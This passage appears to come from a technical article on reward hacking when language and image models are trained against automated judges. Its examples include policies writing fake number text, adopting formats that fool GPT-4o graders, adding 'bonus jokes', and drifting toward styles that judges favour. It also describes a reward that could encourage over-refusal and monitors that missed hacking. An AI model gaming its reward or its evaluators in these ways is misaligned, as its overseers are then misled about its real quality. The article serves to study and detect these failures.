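Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards and tested the results on WISE. For the small model with HPSv2, GPT-4o's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, and consistency hardly changed. With each of the other rewards, realism rose by 0.09 to 0.15. For the larger model with HPSv2, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, well above the starting model's score, but consistency remained slightly below the starting model's.

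A specialised judge also improved realism more than a larger panel did. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model, reached a realism score of 0.49 with the small model, while HPSv2 and ArtifactReward together reached 0.58. The larger panel scored higher on consistency, 0.34 against 0.30, which makes sense because three of its four judges check content.

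Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour. The small model's results support this explanation, since its aesthetic score fell only when HPSv2 was part of the reward, and rose when ArtifactReward joined Grounding DINO or ORM. But if they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic score also rises somewhat with the saturation that HPSv2 rewards. A designer who relied on that score would then have seen the HPSv2 run as a clear success.

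All the evaluations of the trained models used other models as scorers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both general vision-language models, and they may agree about realism partly because they make the same mistakes. The gain also varied by benchmark. With HPSv2 and the small model, ArtifactReward raised faithfulness on EvalAlign from 0.76 to 0.93, but perceived quality on LMM4LMM only from 0.42 to 0.45.

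ArtifactReward would probably not have prevented clip-art flowers. A flat flower with five clean petals has no extra limbs or blending errors, so it could get a high score. A wash in which one petal bleeds into the next might score lower, even though the judge is instructed to ignore artistic style, because the judge was made for pictures that should look like photographs and a watercolour is meant to depart from realism.

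### An earlier drift towards cartoons

Black, Janner and colleagues described how a model's style changes under reward training in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one of the early studies of the method. Their algorithm, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a separate decision and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

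One of their rewards measured how well a picture matched its prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, as in "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model, LLaVA, answered the question "what is happening in this image?" for each picture, and a text-comparison score, BERTScore, measured how much of the prompt's meaning appeared in the answer. With training, the pictures showed the right activities much more often. Nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although style was not part of the reward.

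Black and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The first, which they mention twice, is that pictures of animals doing human activities are more often cartoons than photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data. The second is that simple, cartoon-like pictures may be easier for LLaVA to recognise.

The training-data explanation doesn't require a biased judge. Suppose the starting model answers the dolphin prompt with a photograph 90% of the time and a cartoon 10% of the time, and that 2% of the photographs and 30% of the cartoons show a dolphin on a bike. Then every 100 pictures would include, on average, 1.8 correct photographs and 3 correct cartoons. Training with a judge that scores only correctness would make correct pictures common and the others rare. If training kept the proportions among correct pictures, the share of cartoons would rise from 10% to 63%. The plain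 gradient also gives an extra advantage to the more common kind of success, in this case cartoons, which would raise their share further.

Under the second explanation, LLaVA would score a correct cartoon higher than an equally correct photograph. This is plausible because LLaVA's description is short, and some of it may go to the background. A photograph of a dolphin on a bike in a busy street has more background to describe than a cartoon with a plain background.

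A different judge could solve the problem if LLaVA is responsible, but would not help much if the training data is. In that case, more photographs of unusual scenes might help. To find out which is responsible, one could compare LLaVA's scores for photographs and cartoons of the same scenes. One could also train on scenes that usually appear in photographs, such as a dog on a sofa, and see whether the pictures still turned into cartoons.

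Some of the original prompts, including the dolphin on a bike, had a success rate of zero before training. Black and colleagues point out that the model could improve on them only by applying what it had learned from other prompts. The cartoon style may have spread the same way, from animals the model could already draw as cartoons on a bike to those it could not draw on a bike at all.

### Rewards with a known target

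Other rewards in the same study are easier to interpret. One favored images that made small files after JPEG compression. The trained model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left, because smooth areas take up less space in a JPEG file. The pictures became simple even though the reward didn't measure beauty or content. Any judge whose score rises as a picture gets smoother would push a generator in the same direction, whatever the judge was meant to measure. When the researchers rewarded large files instead, the model added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only noise.

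They also trained a model on the LAION aesthetic score, and its naturalistic animals became artistic drawings. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the same work, describes the results as minimalist black-and-white line drawings and interprets them as what the predictor rates "more aesthetic". But Black adds in a footnote that the team's version of the score was incorrect because of a problem involving number formats and the CLIP image encoder. The drawings are therefore weak evidence of the real predictor's preferences, and Taylor and colleagues found that it scores illustration below impressionism and realism. They do show that a model can learn a style from a software error in its judge as easily as from a real preference.

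The style also carried over to new subjects. Black and colleagues trained the model on 45 animals, then asked it for animals it had not seen during training and for everyday objects such as toasters. Training raised the aesthetic score for these too, though less for objects than for animals. A policy trained to paint one flower might also use its style for other things, but this is weak evidence about a language model that writes code, because it comes from one diffusion model and a narrow set of prompts.

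When the prompt asked for a number of animals, the policy learned to write distorted text that resembled the number, which LLaVA treated as evidence of the count. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This is a clear case of reward hacking, because the reward went up even though the number of turtles was wrong. Text is easy to forbid, unlike a cartoon style, and the gate in the watercolour project rejects pictures that contain it.

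These examples come from an intermediate stage of training. According to Black, the model's images eventually lost all meaningful content in every task. For the paper's comparisons, the researchers looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate. Their judgment therefore affected which styles appear in the published pictures, since earlier versions might have produced fewer cartoons and later versions worse ones.

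### Changing the picture without changing the generator

In all these experiments, the final style could come from the judge, from the starting model or from the path that training took. *Bias at the End of the Score*, which also examined how judges score existing portraits, removed one of these possibilities by leaving the generator's weights alone. It used three generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. For a fixed prompt $p$, each noise input $\varepsilon$ gives one picture $G(\varepsilon, p)$, so a computer can search for the noise whose picture scores highest:

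$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

The search starts with noise, generates a picture from it and scores the picture. It then calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats the process 100 times. A penalty keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives.

The researchers used prompts that named an occupation but not a person's race or gender, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for noise that would produce people from different groups, then optimised that noise for a reward. To classify the pictures, they compared each one's CLIP encoding with the average encodings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Generated people have no self-reported race, so the classes describe only how similar the pictures are to those photographs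 in CLIP's encoding.

Optimising for HPSv2 turned 86% of the pictures classified as Black into pictures classified as White, and optimising for ImageReward turned 81%. Almost all the pictures initially classified as White stayed that way (99% with HPSv2 and 97% with ImageReward).

The generator's weights were frozen, so the style changed because the noise was adjusted to raise the reward, leading to pictures that the generator could already make. This rules out several mechanisms that can spread a style during training. The generator did not forget how to draw anyone, because the original noise still gives the original picture. The change also did not depend on a rare style appearing by chance in a group of samples, or on dividing by a standard deviation, which can enlarge a small gap in the scores.

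The generator's own habits could still explain some of the change. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from four racial groups, but 1,114 of their 1,800 starting pictures were classified as White. Starting noise that produces a Black doctor may be unusual for these generators, and any change to it might return the picture to the default. As a control, the researchers optimised a score that depends only on fine detail in the image, and 10% of the Black subjects became White. Most of the change with HPSv2 and ImageReward therefore needs another explanation. The control is imperfect, because a score for fine detail may not alter a picture's content as much as a score for quality does.

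The researchers found further support when they minimised the HPSv2 score instead. Only 24% of the Black subjects became White, and 31% of the White subjects moved to another class, compared with 1% of the White subjects when they maximised the score. *Bias at the End of the Score* also reports that HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest in matched sets of existing pictures, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". This test did not involve a generator, so a generator's defaults cannot explain the ranking.

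As with Janus-Pro, the trait that came to dominate the pictures depended largely on the judge. With PickScore, only 8% of the Black subjects became White, slightly fewer than in the control. But PickScore led to more sexualised pictures than any other judge. In a separate set of prompts that specified gender, it raised the share of pictures that an automatic filter classified as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This bias may come from the interests of the web users whose choices trained PickScore.

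These percentages do not predict what GRPO would do with the same judges. The search adjusts one picture at a time using the score's gradient, while GRPO gives a policy only a score for each sample. A similar experiment could test for flatness by starting with a loose watercolour from one of these generators, optimising the noise for HPSv3 and checking whether the petals become flat. A program that paints in p5.brush has no such noise input, but one could vary the strength of its bleeds and keep each change that raises the score.

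### Drawing code that became more detailed

Chen and colleagues' work on SVG seems to contradict the idea that automatic judges lead to simple pictures. They trained their model with GRPO and report that its programs grew longer during training. They conclude from case studies and statistics that the model learned to build complex objects from simpler parts. It also added things the prompt had not requested but that suited the scene.

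The reward for valid code came from comparing the rendered picture with the caption, using CLIP or a similar encoder such as SigLIP. When a reference picture was available, a second encoder, DINO, compared it with the generated picture. (This DINO encodes whole images and is not the object detector Grounding DINO.)

Training raised the model's overall benchmark score for content from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100, as graded by a judge model. The prompts tested whether the model could give objects the right colours, shapes and textures, place them correctly and draw the right number of them. On a separate test that used questions about the pictures, the trained model scored 0.596, slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, the strongest commercial model on several of the other tests. These scores measure whether the requested things are present and recognisable, not shading, painterly texture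 or variety of style.

The pictures could therefore have become more detailed while staying flat. A house with a door, four windows and a fence has more detail than a plain square, but each part can still be a shape filled with a single colour. SVG supports gradients and blur, but a matching score does little to reward their use if the house is recognisable without them.

The low starting score also explains why the caption-matching reward favoured detail. Many of the early programs drew nothing recognisable, and at that stage almost every useful addition brings the picture closer to the caption. According to Ba and colleagues' argument, unrequested detail lowers a matching score only once the picture contains everything in the prompt. A weak model given the caption "a dog beside a red bench in a park" has a lot to add, and even trees that the caption does not mention may help by making the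 park easier to recognise.

The reference pictures may have helped as well. A caption can leave out the sky or the pattern on a curtain, but the reference picture contains them. A program that draws these details may therefore get a higher DINO score, even though a comparison with the text wouldn't reward them.

Unlike Narreddi's first rubric, the reward function that Chen and colleagues describe does not reward length directly, so longer code could raise the score only by changing the picture. Their version of GRPO might still have favoured length a little, because it divides each program's contribution by its number of tokens. A long bad program is therefore penalised less per token than a short one. Benchmark scores also rose, so this is unlikely to explain most of the change.

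The same reward might behave differently with a prompt for only a peach hibiscus. Once the policy can draw five peach petals around a central column, it has nothing left to add from the caption. Any reward for a softer edge or a second layer of pigment would then have to come from a part of the score other than caption matching.

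## Why does the reward not show the problem, and which checks do?

Most people watch the average reward during training. It depends only on the judge's scores, so two policies whose pictures get the same scores have the same average reward, however different the pictures look.

The judge from the worked example scores quality plus a bonus of 0.1 for clip art. In hypothetical run A, the paintings improve and the share of clip art stays the same. In hypothetical run B, quality stays the same and the share of clip art grows.

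| Step | Mean reward in both runs | Quality, run A | Clip art, run A | Quality, run B | Clip art, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 10% | 0.50 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 10% | 0.50 | 90% |

Logging the standard deviation of the rewards would hardly help reveal the problem. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the rewards stays at 0.104 in run A and never exceeds 0.112 in run B.

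*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over many outputs, so a rise in the mean reward equals the change in quality plus the change in bias. The training log records only that sum, so it can't show how much of the rise came from each, and quality may have fallen. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it doesn't reduce any bias they all share.

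The training judge's score does not always rise. Narreddi's first run stalled, so *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) is too strong in claiming that a rise is guaranteed. A flat curve is useful evidence that a policy has stopped gaining reward. But high scores can stop distinguishing between outputs. In one language-model run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave all eight responses full marks in 41.2% of groups.

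Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical tasks, using a reward with two parts that they logged separately. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy trained on the total. In six of eight settings, the total kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The policy began to exploit the bonus as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another.

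The rubric score also comes from a language model, so it only approximates quality, but the harm also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Medical training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the remaining two settings, the policy never learned the behavior that earned the bonus, so a run without visible hacking is weak evidence that its judge is unbiased.

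### Why a second judge may not help

A second judge can reveal an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Correlated scores, like those in Narreddi's first rubric, don't show whether judges share mistakes. The correlation between their errors is more informative, but measuring it requires examples with known answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same errors when comparing pairs of text responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each picked the right response 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula applied earlier to Narreddi's judges, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

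Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

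Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among three Gemini models (0.40) as between leading models from different companies (0.42). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a weaker judge may add more new information than another strong one. All these figures come from text. For pictures, a second judge may add little about some defects, since Hong and colleagues found several judges close to chance on malformed objects.

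Even so, a second judge sometimes exposes a problem. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%.

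Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the divergence, because it would only shift that judge's curve by a constant. This is true if the bias affects every answer equally, but a bias about style has a larger effect as the style spreads. For example, if a second judge marked clip art down by 0.1, its average in run B would fall by 0.08 between steps 0 and 300 even if quality stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a second judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers, which had become repetitive and template-like.

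If the second judge instead gives clip art the same bonus, both curves rise in run B. A divergence between two judges is a good reason to look at the pictures, but agreement doesn't rule out a problem.

Two judges can also make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model before and after training with a strong judge. Leading models preferred the trained version when they graded with the training rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline in medical consultation, and a judge from the same model family as the training judge found a smaller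 decline than an outside judge did.

### A held-out test with the same judge

A common safeguard is to test the policy on questions that were not used in training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case where this failed because the judge used in training also scored the test.

Su compared four reward mixtures on four language models, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. One mixture used only HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, and the policy got 1 for a response graded correct and 0 otherwise. Su tracked progress with questions from SimpleQA, another factual set, which never appeared in training, and GPT-4o graded those responses too.

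Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA. Its score on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its graded accuracy on HotpotQA also jumped, from about 30% to about 95%.

Su searched the responses for the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this model's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the original model. About 40 of the 47 responses that GPT-4o accepted did not contain the answer. A word search can miss correct answers that use other words, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large in only one run. Su doesn't explain why the share marked correct is so much lower here than the 95% on the training curve.

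Random grading errors weren't the cause. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, and the average was 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Between 95% and 97% of the individual grades were the same every time, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was accurate.

The model had learned a format. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. Its responses were also longer, with more bold text and bullet points. To test whether this format affected the grades, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to existing responses without changing the answers, then regraded them. Su repeated the test with a different model doing the reformatting.

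| Policy and question set | Marked correct originally | After GPT-4o's reformatting | After the other model's reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Original model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
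| Trained on HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the ordinary models by 7 to 17 points. It lowered the anomalous model's scores in three of four cases, which suggests that the model's own format already suited the judge. In the fourth case, SimpleQA, its score rose by 10 points, which doesn't fit Su's remark that this model "barely moves". The reformatting models might also have corrected some of the answers, which could be checked by searching the reformatted responses for the reference answers.

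If the format explains these gains, GPT-4o had the same bias in every run that used it, but only one policy exploited that bias. Su later switched to a shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem again. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if one run in 16 goes wrong by chance, 20 more runs would show no failures 28% of the time.

### Bonus jokes

Humour, unlike factual questions, has no reference answers to search for. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a LessWrong post, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the judge only rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, the policy repeated well-known jokes. The post then switched to a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality.

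The reward curve looked healthy while the policy learned to write absurd stories, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. GPT-4.1 rewarded these additions. It gave one joke with a bonus about a tiny alien spaceship 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, and the author disagreed with both scores. In another experiment, the judge scored only humour but was told to consider originality. The reward rose again, and one of the top-scoring jokes was about a timeshare in hell.

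The author noticed the bonus jokes by reading the outputs, though there was no particular reason in the reward curve to do so. However, the experiment's evidence of reward hacking depends on one person's judgment of what is funny. Nobody counted the bonus jokes or asked a group of people to rate jokes with and without them.

One reader asked another judge, Claude 3.7, to rate one of the jokes. It gave the joke 6 out of 10, then 3 after the reader explained that it would see both good and bad jokes and should be completely honest. Another reader tried the same approach and still got a 7. A second judge's score may therefore depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the output.

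### Measuring an outcome as well as the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about pictures, so they could measure some outcomes directly. In one experiment, a Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

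In another experiment, the model had to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest reward detected refusal phrases but did not evaluate the content of answers. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points, any response longer than five words earned another 0.1, and each word subtracted 0.01. A vague six-word answer therefore earned 1.54 points, while a useful 100-word answer earned 0.60.

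This reward could also favour refusing too often. The model gained 3 points for refusing a dangerous question and lost 3 for answering it, but lost only 1.5 for refusing a harmless one. The training set had 415 harmless and 234 dangerous questions, so a policy that refused everything would average 0.12 points on this part of the reward, and one that answered everything would average −0.12.

The researchers measured quality with Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that had no part in this reward. As the small model's reward rose, its quality score out of 10 fell, ending 0.98 points lower than before reinforcement learning. The evaluator classed 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking. The proportion was even higher among responses that had gained reward, as we would expect if the reward encouraged the bad behaviour.

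An average can hide such failures. When the reward also included a comparison with a reference answer, the small model's quality score rose by 0.21 on average, but 40% of its responses got worse.

The evaluator was not fully independent, because it belongs to the same model family as the policy. Yao and colleagues also did not check it against large-scale human ratings. The prompt for the quality scores labeled which response came from the trained model and always put that response second, so the labels or the order could have influenced the scores. The chart experiment avoids this problem because a question about a chart has a correct answer.

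### What to check during a run

A request for a watercolour has no single correct answer, so a designer needs several partial checks. The easiest is to look at random samples, which show what a user would get, and at top-scoring samples, which show sooner what the judge scores highly. If clip art makes up 10% of all samples and gets a bonus of 0.1 from the judge, and scores for quality have a standard deviation of 0.1, clip art will make up about a third of the top-scoring tenth.

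A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 5% of pictures, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it. Gradual changes are also hard to notice in single pictures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* distinguishes faults visible in one picture, such as unrequested garbled text, from drift that becomes clear only next to the starting model's picture for the same prompt. The starting model's pictures for a fixed set of prompts are therefore worth saving.

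Automatic monitors also do better when they compare outputs over time. In tests by Wang, Hao and colleagues, monitors that read each step's outputs in isolation missed the hacking in three of six runs, even when given the reward. Agents that could compare early and late outputs detected it in all six, though some badly misjudged when it began.

Another check is to plot each part of the reward separately, along with the correlations between parts. This can show that one part has saturated, that two judges duplicate each other, or that one score is rising at the expense of another. The correlations are more informative when failed renders are excluded. A pairwise score is harder to interpret because it can also change with the reference pictures sampled. None of these plots can reveal an error that all the judges share.

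Tracking specific features can reveal problems that the total reward does not show. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's language models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. No evaluation or training metric flagged the habit. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the investigation to include them. A count then showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1.

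A later investigation found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs that contained the words. The words had also spread to responses without that personality, where this reward didn't apply.

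The same method would work for watercolours. A designer could measure saturation, edge softness and transparency, then check whether pictures with more of each feature get higher rewards than others in their group. A positive result would not prove that the judge rewards the feature itself, since flat flowers might score higher because their petals are better formed. The check also misses features that nobody thinks to measure.

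Diversity within a group is a more general measure, calculated for example as the average distance between the pictures' encodings from a model such as CLIP. A fall in this distance can show that the policy is converging on one look, even if nobody has named the look. But diversity also falls when failed pictures disappear, and the measure doesn't distinguish convergence on clip art from convergence on a good wash.

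Blind human comparison comes closest to measuring the true objective. Raters see two pictures made from the same prompt at different stages of training, unlabeled and in random positions, and choose the better one. The pictures should be sampled at random, since the best ones may hide a general decline. Comparing only the first and last versions of the model can mislead. In one run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The final model was still better than the original, so comparing only those two would have missed the decline.

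Human comparison is slow and expensive, and it won't reveal a bias that the raters share with the judge. It also can't show whether the judge caused the change.

### Testing the judge with matched pairs

A paired test examines the judge separately from the training run. The designer makes flat and painterly versions of the same subject and has the judge choose between them. The two versions should have the same composition, colours and background, so that the judge can't choose one for a reason other than style, such as a larger flower. A p5.brush program can produce such a pair by changing only the bleed, the transparency and the edges.

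Human raters then compare the versions under the same instructions as the judge, and the designer keeps the pairs that split the raters about equally. This selection is imprecise, because even if 70% of people would prefer one version, ten raters will split 5–5 or 6–4 in either direction about a third of the time. A new group of raters should therefore check that neither style wins overall in the selected pairs. If the instructions ask for the better watercolour, raters may reject nearly all the flat versions. The designer can then keep every pair and compare how often the judge and the raters choose the flat version.

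The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A version gets one point if it wins both times and half a point if it wins once. The table shows the average scores different judges would produce.

| Judge's behaviour | Flat wins both times | Painterly wins both times | Each wins once | Flat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently prefers flat in 60% of pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
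| Picks flat with 60% probability each time | 36% | 16% | 48% | 60% |
| Chooses consistently, ignoring style | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first picture | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A judge that prefers flatness picks the flat version in more than 50% of pairs, while an indifferent judge picks it in about 50%. If order affects the judge, swapping the two pictures changes the winner in unusually many pairs. Guessing also produces many such changes, but a judge that guesses picks the first and second pictures equally often. If the flat version always came first, a judge that always picked the first picture would seem to prefer flatness every time.

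To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

With 194 pairs, a win rate above about 57% or below about 43% is statistically significant. Showing each pair in both orders gives 388 verdicts, but the sample size is still 194 pairs, and repeating the question doesn't increase it. In Hossain and colleagues' repeated samples of 100 pairs with ten judges, counting every vote as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

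A 60% win rate can accompany a large change in the model's style. If a judge's scores for pictures in the same style vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bonus of only 0.036 would produce that win rate. Under the exponential tilting formula, with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the same bonus would raise clip art from 10% of samples to about 40%. The bonus of 0.1 in the worked example would give a win rate of about 76%, which 27 pairs would usually detect. Detecting a 55% win rate would take 783 pairs, and by the same calculation the bonus behind it could still raise clip art to 21%. A result close to 50% from 194 pairs therefore doesn't show that the judge is harmless.

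A pointwise judge such as HPSv3 scores each image separately, so order doesn't matter. The average difference between the flat and painterly scores estimates the bonus, and the designer can compare it with the spread of scores in a training group. With either kind of judge, the test covers only the feature that differs between the versions. It may also give different results for crude paintings from early in training and polished ones from later, so the pairs should resemble the policy's output at both stages.

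A win rate near 50% could mean that the judge ignores style or that it can't distinguish good paintings from bad ones. To find out which, the designer can add pairs in a single style where raters clearly prefer one picture, such as a clear wash and a muddy one. A judge that also scores 50% on these can't guide the policy towards better paintings. If the judge chooses well on these pairs and shows no preference on the original pairs, but the reward still stalls, the designer can next check the trainer's settings and whether the policy ever produces a painterly flower.

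## Whose taste does a hand-rated reference pool teach?

In his second rubric, Narreddi gave 0.60 of the reward to comparisons with paintings he had chosen himself. He looked at 1,664 generated images one at a time and sorted them into "love", "okay" and "nope". He kept 581 in his pool and put 117 of them, or 7% of the images he rated, in the top tier. The judge compared each new painting with two references from this tier.

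He had also planned to train a small reward model on the ratings, but did not get to it. Such a model could also have learned from the images he marked "nope", which a comparison with his favourites does not use.

Narreddi has not published his pool, so Hugging Face built its own for the September 2026 reproduction. Four open-weight models wrote p5.brush programs, each working from a real photograph of a hibiscus. A vision model criticised every sketch in writing, and the four models revised their code over three rounds. The article's author then rated the final pictures one at a time and kept 178, again in "love" and "okay" tiers. GLM-5.2 had made 64 of them, Kimi-K3 57, and two Qwen models the remaining 57. The author had picked these four models because they wrote a valid program every time in a quick check. Selecting for reliable coding had therefore narrowed the range of styles before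 the rating began.

Each new painting is compared with four references, two from each tier, and a win earns the same reward against either tier. Narreddi used only his top tier, but Hugging Face used both so that a weak early policy would sometimes win. If an early painting had a 40% chance of beating an "okay" reference and a 5% chance of beating a "love" one, it would win no comparisons 81% of the time against four "love" references, but only 32% of the time against two of each.

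OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* shows what can happen when a policy almost never wins. It describes attempts to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. One part of the reward checked the geometry, and a vision model could judge the rest. The judge scored only 2 of the untrained model's 24 drawings above zero. Two runs without the judge raised the geometry score from about 0.37 to 0.62 and 0.64. A run with the judge ended at 0.32, because 65% of the reward now depended on the judge's score, which was nearly always zero. The untrained watercolour model was in a better position, since it already won about 30% of its comparisons.

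The easier tier also makes the win rate harder to interpret. A policy that beats every "okay" painting and no "love" painting wins half its comparisons. A policy with a win rate of 0.70 could be beating "love" paintings as little as 40% of the time.

### What the references can change

Hugging Face describes the pool as the reward function and says that the pairwise judge's only standard is the pool. The formula for preferences suggests a smaller role. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and write $u(x)$ for the score that would explain how often it picks painting $x$. Against references $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the expected share of wins is

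$$W(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y_j))}}$$

Every term in the sum rises with $u(x)$, so whichever of two new paintings has the higher $u$ also has the higher expected share of wins, whatever the pool contains. Suppose the judge prefers clip art, so that $u$ is 2 for a flat flower and 1 for a loose wash. Against references with a $u$ of 0, the flat flower wins 88% of the time and the wash 73%. Against references at 3, they win 27% and 12% of the time. At 6, they win 1.8% and 0.7%, and the judge provides almost no signal. The flat flower stays ahead even if the person who built the pool strongly dislikes clip art.

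A vision-language model does not have to follow this formula. When it compares a new painting with a reference, it may treat the reference's style as the standard, whether that style is loose and bleeding or crisp. The pool could then change which style wins. The judge's written instructions could also favour painterly work, but they would do so whatever the pool.

Hugging Face says that a different set of pictures would change the reward without any change to the code. It would certainly change the size of the reward. To find out whether it would also change the style, one could train two policies with the same judge and instructions, one against a pool of loose flowers and the other against a pool of flat ones. Hugging Face did swap the pool once, but none of its runs were learning at the time.

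### A flat curve with its cause in the trainer

Before the successful runs, the reproduction produced a long series of flat reward curves. Hugging Face first suspected the reward. It swapped the pool, removed random variation from the renderer and turned off the pairwise judge, but the curve stayed flat each time. The first run in which the model learned anything was a simple control task with no browser and no judges, and it led to the discovery that the learning rate had been too low.

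The fix consisted of four changes to the trainer's settings:

- **Learning rate:** It rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005.
- **Schedule:** The old schedule lowered the rate in a straight line, so three quarters of the total learning was due in the first half of the run. The new one kept the rate constant after a five-step warm-up.
- **Layers:** The trainer used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. A list written for another kind of network had attached these weights to only ten of the model's forty layers. The new setting covered all forty.
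- **Scaling:** The trainer stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation had caused trouble whenever the gate rejected a painting. Suppose seven paintings have rewards from 0.60 to 0.72 in steps of 0.02. Their standard deviation is 0.04, so after the division the best and the worst are 3 units apart. If an eighth painting fails and gets 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.22 and the same two paintings are only 0.54 units apart. One failed program could remove most of the signal that separated good watercolours from less good ones. Without the division, the gap is 0.12 in both cases.

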